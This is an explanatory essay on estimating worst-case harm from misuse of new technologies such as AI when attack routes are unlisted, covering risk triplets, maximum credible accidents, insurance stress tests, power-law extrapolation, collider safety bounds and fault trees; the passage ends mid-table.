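# Estimating worst-case harm from misuse when the ways of attacking are not known in advance

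## What a worst-case misuse estimate is and why a missing list of attacks matters

A worst-case misuse estimate is a judgement of the most damage people could plausibly do with a technology if they set out to cause harm. Regulators and companies want one when deciding whether to release a technology, restrict it or pay for protection against it. The usual method is to list the attack routes, meaning the sequences of steps someone could use to turn a capability into harm, and look for the most damaging one.

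Assessors sometimes have to estimate the worst-case harm from misuse without a list of possible attacks. For example, a laboratory may find that its newest AI model can do something no earlier model could, before anyone has catalogued how a criminal or a hostile government might abuse that ability. More often a list exists, but the people who wrote it suspect it is incomplete. In both cases the difficulty comes from uncatalogued routes, which are ways of attacking that appear on no list the assessors use.

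### Risk as a set of scenarios

Nuclear engineers argued over the same trouble half a century ago, and the standard definition of risk comes out of that argument. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each thing that can happen is a scenario, sᵢ, with a probability pᵢ and an amount of damage xᵢ. The risk is the whole set of these triplets:

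R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in the *Queen Elizabeth*. A dangerous ability in an AI model is likewise a hazard, and its risk depends on who might use it and what would hinder them. Formally, Kaplan and Garrick define risk as a list of scenarios with their probabilities and damages, and a hazard as the same list without the probabilities. A worst-case estimate takes the largest damage from this second list, with at most a rough check that the scenario is believable.

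For misuse, analysts usually split the likelihood in two, because an attack needs someone to try it and then has to work. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build their six-step method on this version of the formula:

risk = frequency of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Take a capability with three known routes. All the numbers below are invented, and the harm is in arbitrary units.

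| Route | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Successes per year | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10% | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 200 | 10 |
| C | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |

The total is 22 units a year. Routes B and C contribute equally to it, although B means a moderate loss about once in twenty years and C a loss five times as large about once in a century. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the slogan "risk is probability times consequence" because multiplying the two makes such different prospects look alike. They preferred to keep the whole curve, which plots each level of damage against the chance of suffering at least that much. If at most one attack succeeds in any year, the chance of losing 10 units or more in a year is 26%, of losing 200 or more 6%, and of losing 1,000 units 1%. In 2025, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a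 risk analyst at Stanford, still described risk by the chances that losses exceed different levels.

Kaplan and Garrick considered a single curve insufficient because nobody knows the frequencies exactly. Their fuller definition replaces each pᵢ with a probability distribution over possible frequencies, which produces a family of curves. An analyst can then say with 90% confidence, for example, that losses of 200 units or more occur no more often than a given rate.

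All of this describes uncertainty about the attacks in the table. The curve stops at 1,000 units because route C is the worst attack anyone listed.

### The row that is not there

Suppose there is a fourth route, D. Someone attempts it once in fifty years on average, a quarter of attempts succeed, and each success does 20,000 units of harm. That comes to 0.005 successes and 100 units of expected harm a year. Nobody has thought of D, so it has no row and adds zero to the total, just as if someone had investigated it and found it impossible. The estimate is still 22 units a year when it should be 122, and more careful estimates for routes A, B and C would not add the missing 100.

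Kaplan and Garrick give the example of some people in Los Angeles who put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If someone had asked the man whether it was risky to reach in for his mail, he would have said of course not.

The completeness problem is the difficulty of showing that a list leaves out nothing important. Critics raised it against the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 assessment of accidents at nuclear power plants. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase the critics as arguing that the list of possible scenarios is infinite and no analysis can cover them all, so careful work on the identified scenarios gives no reassurance about the rest. Kaplan and Garrick granted the point and made two replies.

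One argument was that every alternative has the same flaw. Deciding not to build reactors also has consequences that nobody has listed, so incompleteness by itself cannot favour either choice. This partly applies to AI, because withholding a model means giving up protective uses that nobody has listed either. But the argument only works if the gaps on both sides are roughly similar in size, which is not obvious when one option has decades of experience behind it and the other has none.

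The other, practical reply was to add a row N + 1, called "other", for everything not listed elsewhere, and to estimate its frequency like that of any other row. TU Delft's online textbook *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* describes the extra row as a common device. Assessors always have one piece of evidence about this row, because anything in it that had already happened would have a row of its own. Kaplan and Garrick apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to this absence of events. If events arrive at a constant average rate φ, then T years without one multiply the prior plausibility of that rate by e^(−φT). A long operating record therefore makes high rates much less plausible. For a capability that appeared last month, T is nearly zero and the multiplier is nearly 1 for any ordinary rate, so the assessors' estimate barely changes.

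The theorem gives a frequency for "other" but no xᵢ for the damage column, which is the value a worst-case estimate is meant to provide.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later distinguished between gaps that analysts know about and gaps they do not in its guidance document NUREG-1855. A known gap might be a missing analysis of earthquakes or of accidents during shutdown. Analysts can make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about a known gap and show that even then it adds little risk. Under the guidance, this works only for known gaps, and unknown ones are left to other measures, such as safety margins. This limit is notable because nuclear analysts are studying a particular machine and have drawings of its parts.

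### Four numbers that people call the worst case

Any of four quantities may answer the question of how bad misuse could get. They take very different values even when calculated from the same invented figures, and adding route D changes only some of them.

| Quantity | Routes A, B and C | Route D added |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | 22 | 122 |
| 95th percentile of yearly harm | 200 | 200 |
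| Worst plausible harm | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Bound | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Expected harm is the long-run average. It is useful for comparing costs but describes any particular year poorly, since in this example about three years in four have no harm.

The 95th percentile is the lowest level that yearly harm stays at or below in at least 95% of years. With three routes, harm stays at or below 10 units in 94% of years and at or below 200 in 99%, so the 95th percentile is 200. Adding route D doesn't change the 95th percentile and raises the 99th only from 200 to 1,000, far below 20,000. Even when a rare disaster is on the list, a high percentile can be well below the harm it would cause.

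Estimating the worst plausible harm requires a judgement about which harms are believable. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand distinguish the worst case, the highest consequence that is physically possible however unlikely, from the worst credible case, the highest plausible or reasonably believable consequence among identified scenarios. Because it covers only identified scenarios, a worst credible case can only be as bad as the worst scenario that someone has already described, which is why the entry in the table jumps twentyfold when D appears.

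The looser definition of a worst case is the worst thing physically possible. Abrahamsson's Lund University dissertation, *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, points out that whatever worst case an analyst builds, it is always possible to imagine something less likely that makes it worse. Engineers mostly settle for a "plausible upper bound", as when they design a building against a severe but believable fire. Abrahamsson objects that nobody can tell how cautious one plausible upper bound is compared with another. The choice between expected harm and worst case also affects which attack route gets attention, because routes B and C have the same expected harm but worst cases that differ fivefold.

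A true bound is a value that harm cannot exceed under stated assumptions. The 50,000 in the table assumes that everything within reach of the capability is worth 50,000 units in total and that an attack can destroy no more than that. This bound holds whether or not anyone knows about D. However, it is fifty times the harm from the worst listed route and gives a decision-maker very little information about what is likely. It also fails if damage can spread to things not counted in the 50,000.

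Much confusion in published figures comes from mixing up these four, usually by calling a plausible upper bound or a high percentile "the maximum". Legal definitions of catastrophic harm add another kind of number, a threshold for how large a loss must be to count as catastrophic, which is not an estimate of harm.

### Why general-purpose AI makes the gap wider

Any technology can have uses its makers never thought of. For several reasons, it is unusually hard to list every misuse of general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse images and do much else.

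Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, which together reach billions of people. Developers and regulators struggle to track all the uses of a single model, and tests before release cannot reveal every way it might fail.

Developers also cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new AI model, according to Bengio and colleagues. Any list of misuses drawn up before training is therefore made without knowing everything the model will be able to do.

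A model's abilities can also change after release, because they depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other systems it works with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. It adds that evaluators may test a model with less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. A list of attacks that is accurate for the model as tested may therefore no longer be accurate a year later.

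Some of the gap is due to neglect. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Companies that publish safety frameworks do more, but Bengio and colleagues find that those frameworks focus on a subset of domains, mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. More effort would lengthen these lists but would not resolve what Bengio and colleagues call the "unknown unknowns", the risks that nobody is yet considering.

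### Uplift, marginal risk and absolute risk

Much of the evidence on AI misuse concerns uplift, the difference the model makes, rather than total harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift broadly as any change in human capability or performance, good or bad, that comes from access to AI. In work on misuse, it generally means how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with working without it. Some companies include uplift in their safety policies. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets its threshold at "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, and measures it with controlled trials that compare a group using the model with a group working without it.

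Suppose a model raises the chance of success on route B from 5% to 8%, an uplift of three percentage points. With one attempt a year and 200 units of harm per success, expected annual harm on that route rises from 10 units to 16. The extra 6 units are the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds, and the 16 units are the absolute risk, which is the total. The worst plausible harm on route B is still 200 units. A model changes the worst case when it opens a new route or makes a success more damaging. A trial that measures only success rates on a known task can miss both of these changes, as well as a rise in the number of people who try.

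Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, explain why assessors still rely on marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little data for estimating absolute risk, but a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. However, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

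The choice of baseline also matters. Williams and colleagues list several possible baselines: human performance, the models available at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. If each of five successive models adds 2 units a year over its predecessor, every release looks minor, but the total has risen by 10. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' policies and finds them inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with one that already contains the riskiest models on the market.

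Measuring marginal risk instead of absolute risk loses most of its advantage for an attack that nobody has listed. Because nobody has identified the attack, nobody has measured how often people succeed at it without the model. If the attack is possible only with the model, the marginal risk equals the absolute risk.

Assessors do have records of past damage, scenarios, expert judgement and tests of the AI models, and they often combine them. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, for instance, draws on historical cases, a risk model and a survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters.

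## Estimating the damage without specifying the attack

An assessor who has no list of attacks can start from the damage. Regulators and insurers have assumed a loss and worked out what would follow, statisticians have extrapolated from past losses, and physicists have argued that a feared loss cannot happen. Several of these methods come from the study of accidents, where nobody is trying to make the outcome worse, which causes problems when assessors apply them to misuse.

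### The maximum credible accident

In the 1950s, companies that wanted to build a nuclear reactor in the US had to tell the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the regulator, how much radiation the public might receive in the worst believable accident. Their answers varied widely, according to *10 CFR 2.802 Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer's history and critique of the rules. Each company made its own assumptions about the size of the release and proposed its own acceptable dose. In 1962 the AEC published dose limits and a standard calculation, which is set out in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962).

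The calculation starts from the "maximum credible accident", one whose hazard no other credible accident would exceed during the life of the plant. For a water-cooled reactor, this was usually the complete break of a major coolant pipe followed by melting of the fuel. The pipe break explains why the fuel might melt, but the later steps hardly depend on it. Engineers assume that the reactor building receives all the noble gases in the fuel, half the halogens (the group that includes iodine) and 1% of the radioactive solids. They also assume that half the iodine then sticks to surfaces inside the building, and that the material still in the air leaks out at 0.1% a day.

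Next, engineers calculate the dose at different distances. Someone at the edge of the exclusion area, the land the company controls, must receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid in the first two hours. The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and 25 rem was the once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers. The same limits apply to someone who stays at the outer edge of a wider low-population zone while the whole radioactive cloud passes. The nearest large centre of population must be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as that outer edge.

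The most certain number in the estimate is the amount of radioactive material in the reactor, which engineers can work out fairly closely from its power history. DiNunno and colleagues called the amount that would escape "unpredictable", and wrote that nobody knew how cautious the usual assumptions were in any given case. Parillo points out that the result also depends on the reactor building staying intact. DiNunno and colleagues acknowledged that worse accidents were conceivable, and the AEC added the required distance to large towns partly for that reason. A 1961 draft of the rules stated more bluntly that even in an accident too severe to count as credible, "the number of people killed should not be catastrophic". Several commenters objected to the wording, and the AEC left it out of the final rule.

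By the late 1970s, some people at the NRC worried that companies could make almost any site pass by adding safety systems to the design. A task force recommended fixed distances instead of dose calculations. After many objections, the NRC kept the calculations, and in 1996 it adopted a single combined limit of 25 rem for new reactors. Parillo argues that this limit allows a higher thyroid dose than the 1962 limits did, and proposes lowering it to 10 rem.

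In July, the NRC (2026) proposed a much broader rewrite, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Engineers would use fixed thresholds to sort events into those a plant must be designed for and those beyond its design, so that safety assessments concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". Companies could also build in more populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. Under rules like these, safety assessments depend more on which events engineers list and how they sort them, so the completeness problem comes back.

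The method is hard to apply to AI misuse, mainly because nothing in a model limits the damage in the way that the amount of radioactive material in a reactor limits what an accident can release. The damage from a misused model depends on what people do with it and what they attack. Distance offers little protection from software, and a fixed leak rate would be hard to justify because attackers can look for the weakest point in a barrier. Assessors can still use a narrower version of the method, in which they assume that a model's safeguards have failed completely and ask whether everyone else's defences would cope.

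### Insurers' loss scenarios

Insurers need to know how much a single disaster could cost them so that they can hold enough money to pay the claims. They traditionally estimate this with the probable maximum loss. Definitions vary, but it is often the loss they expect to exceed only once in a given number of years, such as 200. Despite its name, this is a high percentile, not a maximum. Losses have a 0.5% chance of exceeding the 200-year figure in any one year, and about a 14% chance of exceeding it at least once in 30 years. Policies also usually limit the payout, which caps the insurer's loss but not society's.

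Insurers have long records of hurricane claims but no such record for a cyberattack on the world's payment systems, so they use scenario stress tests, in which analysts assume that the event has happened and trace the losses. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published one in 2023 with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* describes the scenario, which begins with a sophisticated attack on several financial firms at once. Payments then fail, and businesses around the world suffer. Lloyd's estimated the lost economic output in 107 countries at three levels of severity.

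The headline figure was $3.5 trillion over five years. Losses ranged from $2.2 trillion at the lowest severity to $16 trillion at the highest, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so the worst case is more than four times the headline figure. The researchers gave the scenario a probability of about 3.3%, or once in 30 years, as reported in The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*. Insurance would cover only a small part of the loss. Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023) puts total cyber insurance premiums in 2022 at about $9.2 billion.

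A stress test of this kind needs a target, a length of disruption and a model of how the economy responds. It needs little detail about the attack, because a shop that cannot take payments loses the same sales whichever flaw the attackers used. This makes it one of the more useful methods for estimating harm from misuse. But somebody still has to think of the target. The Lloyd's scenario is one of a list of nine, and its 3.3% applies only to the event it describes.

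### Making past disasters worse

Analysts can also take a disaster that happened and ask how it might have gone worse. Woo (2017), a catastrophe analyst at the modelling firm Risk Management Solutions, calls such an alternative history a "downward counterfactual". One of his examples is WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. Woo suggests that the global loss might have been ten times higher if WannaCry had spread before the patch existed.

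*Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* turns the idea into a systematic search. Risk analysts already add invented extreme events to the historical record, but the paper argues from past experience that they still miss crucial ones. It proposes starting from the recorded events and searching outwards for the missing extremes. The problem is worst where records are short. Woo (2022) notes in *Downward counterfactual insights into weather extremes* that reliable measurements of rainfall and wind in many regions go back only a few decades, which is often too short a period for reliable statistics on rare events.

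Near misses are especially useful to study because people who have escaped a disaster tend to feel lucky and put off acting. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* argues that thinking through how the event could have been worse can lead them to act sooner. It uses the example of PG&E, the Californian electricity company that went bankrupt after the 2018 Camp Fire.

An altered version of a real disaster is easier to defend than an invented one, since most of it happened. But the method has no rule for how much can be altered before the scenario stops being plausible. If one change makes the loss ten times larger, a second might do the same again. The method also gives no probability for the altered event. For a new AI capability, assessors can only rework incidents that involved older tools, and even a much worse version of WannaCry would still resemble the original attack.

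### Extrapolating from the size of past attacks

Statisticians can estimate the chance of an attack larger than most or all of those on record without asking how anyone would carry it out. They fit a curve to the sizes of past attacks and extend it. For many kinds of harm, a good candidate for that curve is a power law:

P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1), for x ≥ x_min

Here X is the size of an event, such as the number of people it kills, and x_min is the size above which the curve fits. The formula gives the chance that an event in this upper range, or tail, is larger than x. The exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare. If α is 2.4, the chance of exceeding x falls by a factor of 10^1.4, or about 25, each time x grows tenfold, so attacks that kill more than 1,000 people would be about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill more than 100. Statisticians call a distribution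 "heavy-tailed" when very large values remain this common. Human heights are not heavy-tailed, since no adult is ten times as tall as another.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied this approach to 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. Among attacks that killed at least 10 people, they found an α of 2.4 ± 0.1. They then removed the attack on New York of September 11, 2001, which killed 2,749 people by the count they used, and used the remaining data to estimate the probability of an attack at least that large. The largest remaining attack had killed about 500 people.

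To allow for chance, Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 random samples from the record, fitted a curve to each and used it to calculate the probability. They repeated this with two other heavy-tailed curves.

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, x_min fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, x_min estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
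| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The first row corresponds to a chance of roughly 1 in 37,000 for any single deadly attack, or 30% over 13,274 attacks. Clauset and Woodard concluded that the size of the September 11 attack was not a statistical outlier. But their headline range of 11–35% covers only the best estimate from each curve, and the intervals in the table run from 6% to 67%. Statistical tests did not establish which curve was right.

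They also forecast the chance of another attack of that size somewhere in the world between 2012 and 2021. The forecast was 4–12% assuming 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% assuming 2,000, and 64–94% assuming 10,000. The number of attacks affected the result more than the choice of curve. This is a problem for applying the method to AI misuse, where one of the main worries is that more people will be able to attempt attacks.

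A power law also doesn't provide a worst case. It gives every size some probability, including death tolls larger than the world's population, so any ceiling has to come from outside the data. Collecting more data doesn't produce a ceiling either, because the largest attack in a record tends to be deadlier when the record is longer. With α at 2.4, a record with ten times as many attacks will typically have a largest attack about five times as deadly. Errors in α also have a larger effect the further the estimate is extrapolated. An attack a hundred times larger is about 400 times rarer if α is 2.3 and 1,000 times rarer if α is 2.5.

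For international attacks, where the attacker and target come from different countries, Clauset and Woodard found an α of only 1.93. On that curve, an attack ten times as deadly is only about 8.5 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds more to the expected number of deaths than the step before, and the formula has no finite average. An assessor who tries to estimate the expected harm instead of the worst case may therefore be unable to get that number from the data either.

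The forecasts assume that the process behind the attacks stays the same. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that this is unlikely to hold in the long term, partly because technology changes. Their data also reflect whatever police and governments did to prevent attacks or limit the damage, so the results apply to a world with similar protection. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), which introduces the published discussion, reports that other statisticians questioned whether attacks are independent and come from the same distribution. A new capability can change how many people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how much harm they do, and data from before it existed don't reflect these changes. For familiar kinds of misuse, the tail of past losses is still a useful check on claims that an unprecedented loss is impossible.

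### Natural precedent

Particle physicists have tried to show that a disaster cannot happen, whatever its mechanism. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that its collisions might destroy the Earth. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues responded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, partly by pointing out that similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years, as cosmic rays (fast particles from space) hit matter and one another.

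One fear was that a collision might tip empty space into a different, lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10^47 comparable natural collisions have happened close enough for their effects to have reached us. RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10^11. If 10^47 collisions have done no harm, the chance per collision is probably no more than about 1 in 10^47, which limits the risk over RHIC's lifetime to about 2 × 10^−36.

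Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, made a similar case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. They calculated that cosmic-ray collisions had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun. But new particles made by cosmic rays would move fast, while those made by the LHC would tend to be slow, so a dangerous object that would pass through the Earth if a cosmic ray produced it might stay there if a collider did. Ellis and colleagues therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast particles. A legal critique, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), observes that the physics paper behind this argument ultimately relied on eight particular white dwarfs.

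The debate over RHIC shows how much a bound on risk can depend on how closely past events must match the new one to count as precedents. Some feared that the collider would produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz found in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that the simplest argument from the Moon's survival limits the risk only to about one in a thousand for five years of running. They used evidence from the stars to obtain a much lower figure. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* points out that if only the collisions most like RHIC's count as precedents, the Moon gives no bound at all. Jaffe and colleagues replied to this sort of worry that "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions", and said that their confidence came mainly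 from theory.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected instead that a bound can sound tiny and still allow many expected deaths. The main bound from Dar and colleagues was 2 × 10^−8, which allows up to 120 expected deaths when multiplied by six billion people. The most cautious bound from Jaffe and colleagues allows up to 60,000. Kent noted that these are upper limits and that the true risk might be far lower. But the first version of the Jaffe review had called some of its bounds comfortable, and Jaffe and colleagues withdrew those remarks after he objected.

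The collider argument works because nature has repeated much the same event an enormous number of times, and misuse has no comparable precedent. Decades without a disaster among people who lacked a capability are weak evidence about people who have it, especially if those people are looking for the one harmful use that works. Physical limits on the damage exist, but for a general-purpose technology they are usually too high to guide decisions.

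### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a very strong bound is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a calculated probability is really the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

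They give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose readers think there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

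One chance in a thousand of a mistake is not a pessimistic guess, because Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. The mistake may be in the calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. It may also be in the model, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Leaving out an attack route is also a mistake in the model, which can lack something important even when every calculation is correct.

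Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is as low as one in a billion, almost any correction for extra uncertainty will raise it. A harder problem is that nobody knows what value to give P(X | not A). Jaffe and colleagues had already noted that the loopholes in their bounds, even if real, would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely, and a good deal of ordinary physics would still count against a collider disaster. Ord and colleagues nevertheless thought it too bold, without a further argument, to assume that the chance of disaster given a flaw in the LHC's safety case was below 0.15%.

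For misuse, there is less reason to expect P(X | not A) to be tiny, since people do carry out attacks and some succeed. In another invented example, assessors estimate a 1 in 100,000 chance of a loss above some ceiling. They think there is a 5% chance that the argument behind this estimate is flawed and, if it is, a 2% chance of such a loss. The total probability is then 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 1 in 1,000. Refining the 1 in 100,000 estimate would barely change this total.

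A second, independent argument would help much more. If it also had a 5% chance of being flawed, both would fail together only 0.25% of the time, and the total would fall to about 1 in 17,000, as long as either argument alone could support the original figure. Ord and colleagues praise a later LHC analysis for layering its arguments this way, so that if one fails, the next still supports the conclusion. Independence is hard to achieve for misuse, however, because two arguments that rely on the same list of attack routes can both fail if the list omits one.

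## Lists of scenarios, what they leave out and attackers who adapt

Most assessments of misuse still start from a list of scenarios because a list, unlike a single damage figure, shows defenders where to act. Analysts build these lists mainly with methods engineers developed for machines. Experiments suggest that people who work from such a list think too little about what is missing from it. Misuse adds another problem because attackers can look for the gaps.

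### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to its causes. Engineers introduced the method in 1961 to study possible faults in a missile launch control system, but a car that won't start is an easier example. The failure to start goes at the top of the diagram. The main causes, such as a flat battery, an empty fuel tank or an ignition fault, go on the next level, and each has its own causes below it. A battery may be flat because someone left the headlights on or because it is old.

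"Or" gates and "and" gates connect the levels. At an "or" gate, any one of the causes below is enough to produce the event above. At an "and" gate, the event happens only if all of them occur together. If the causes are independent, the probabilities are:

P(or) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

P(and) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose that on any given morning a car has a 2% chance of a flat battery, a 1% chance of an empty tank and a 0.5% chance of ignition failure. Any one of the three stops the car, so the chance that it won't start is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 3.5%. Suppose also that taxis are unavailable on 10% of mornings, and that the driver misses work only when the car won't start and there is no taxi. The chance of missing work is then about 0.35%.

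That last step is wrong if the same thing can cause both failures. A very cold night might flatten the battery and also keep taxis off the road. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a review of how people judge risks, gives a more serious example from the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together.

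An event tree works in the other direction, from a first event to its possible consequences. For example, a driver leaves the headlights on overnight. The battery may or may not go flat, and if it does, a neighbour may or may not be able to help. Each branch has a probability that depends on the branches before it. If the driver leaves the lights on one night in 100, the battery then goes flat half the time, and nobody can help on 30% of those mornings, the driver misses work for this reason about once in 670 nights. Other paths through the tree end in a short delay or none, so an event tree can show several levels of damage, whereas a fault tree deals with one outcome at a time.

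An event tree suits a new capability better in one respect, because assessors know the capability but not yet its outcomes. But somebody has to think of every branch in either kind of tree. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers knew about the cargo compartment and the vital control systems but had not realised that a loss of pressure in the compartment would destroy those systems.

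### Building a list for AI

Analysts can also generate scenarios by listing the types of attacker, the possible targets and the means of attack, and then considering every combination. Five types of attacker, ten targets and ten means give 500 combinations, probably including some that nobody would have thought of otherwise. But the combinations still leave out any attack that uses a means not on the list.

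*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses different categories. Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chances and consequences of accidents, often with trees. The paper argues that standard fault trees can be inadequate for AI. Engineers can divide an electricity grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine the failure rates of the parts, but nobody can yet divide a neural network in a comparable way. A model may also find ways of meeting its objectives that its designers did not anticipate.

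Their method therefore starts from the properties of the AI system. Assessors work through its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its "affordances", meaning what its setting allows it to do, such as use other software. For each of these they look for hazards, and then trace the paths by which a hazard could harm society. They place the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands, because they have too little data for exact figures, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. According to Murray and colleagues, the method suggests estimating the likelihood of a misuse scenario as:

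P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Murray and colleagues object that the approach produces a "potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios". For example, twenty capabilities, twenty fields of knowledge and twenty affordances make 8,000 combinations, and an assessor who spent an hour on each would need about four years of full-time work. In practice, assessors have to discard most of the list. Murray and colleagues cut down 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, partly by favouring attacks that had happened before, and kept a few novel elements for variety. But favouring precedent tends to remove unprecedented attacks, the ones it is most important to include in a worst-case estimate.

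Adding detail to a scenario can also leave out ways of attacking. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who estimates the chance that an attacker will complete a whole step may allow for several ways of doing so without naming them. If analysts divide that step into specific sub-steps, the estimate covers only the ways they have written down.

Wisakanto and colleagues don't expect their list to be complete. They put unknown unknowns in a separate category and recommend repeated assessment, continued exploration of how systems fail, and an ample buffer in the estimate. But to choose the size of that buffer, assessors have to judge how much risk is missing from the list.

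A pre-mortem relies more openly on imagination. Before starting a project, the people involved suppose that it has already failed and explain what went wrong. This makes it easier to raise doubts, since everyone has accepted the failure as a premise. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, applies the technique to choices by AI developers, distributors and governments. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

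Such predictions improve on most lists of scenarios, which contain no claims that events could contradict. But nobody can check predictions about the first attack until one has happened, and even nine correct predictions would show only that the authors had understood that attack, not that they had thought of all the others.

### Why people underestimate "all other causes"

Analysts who know that their fault tree is incomplete often add a branch for all other causes, much like the "other" row that Kaplan and Garrick proposed. But people tend to give this branch too little weight, as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed in a 1978 experiment with a fault tree for a car that won't start.

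One group of students saw a full tree with six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". Two other groups saw pruned trees with three of the six main branches missing. Every group read that the main categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities. The students then imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many fell under each branch.

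Students who allowed properly for the missing branches would have added the full share of those branches to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues report the results, and those from a repeat of the study with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. The last column shows how large the "other" share should have been, judging by the answers of people who saw the full tree.

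| Group | People | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branches | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
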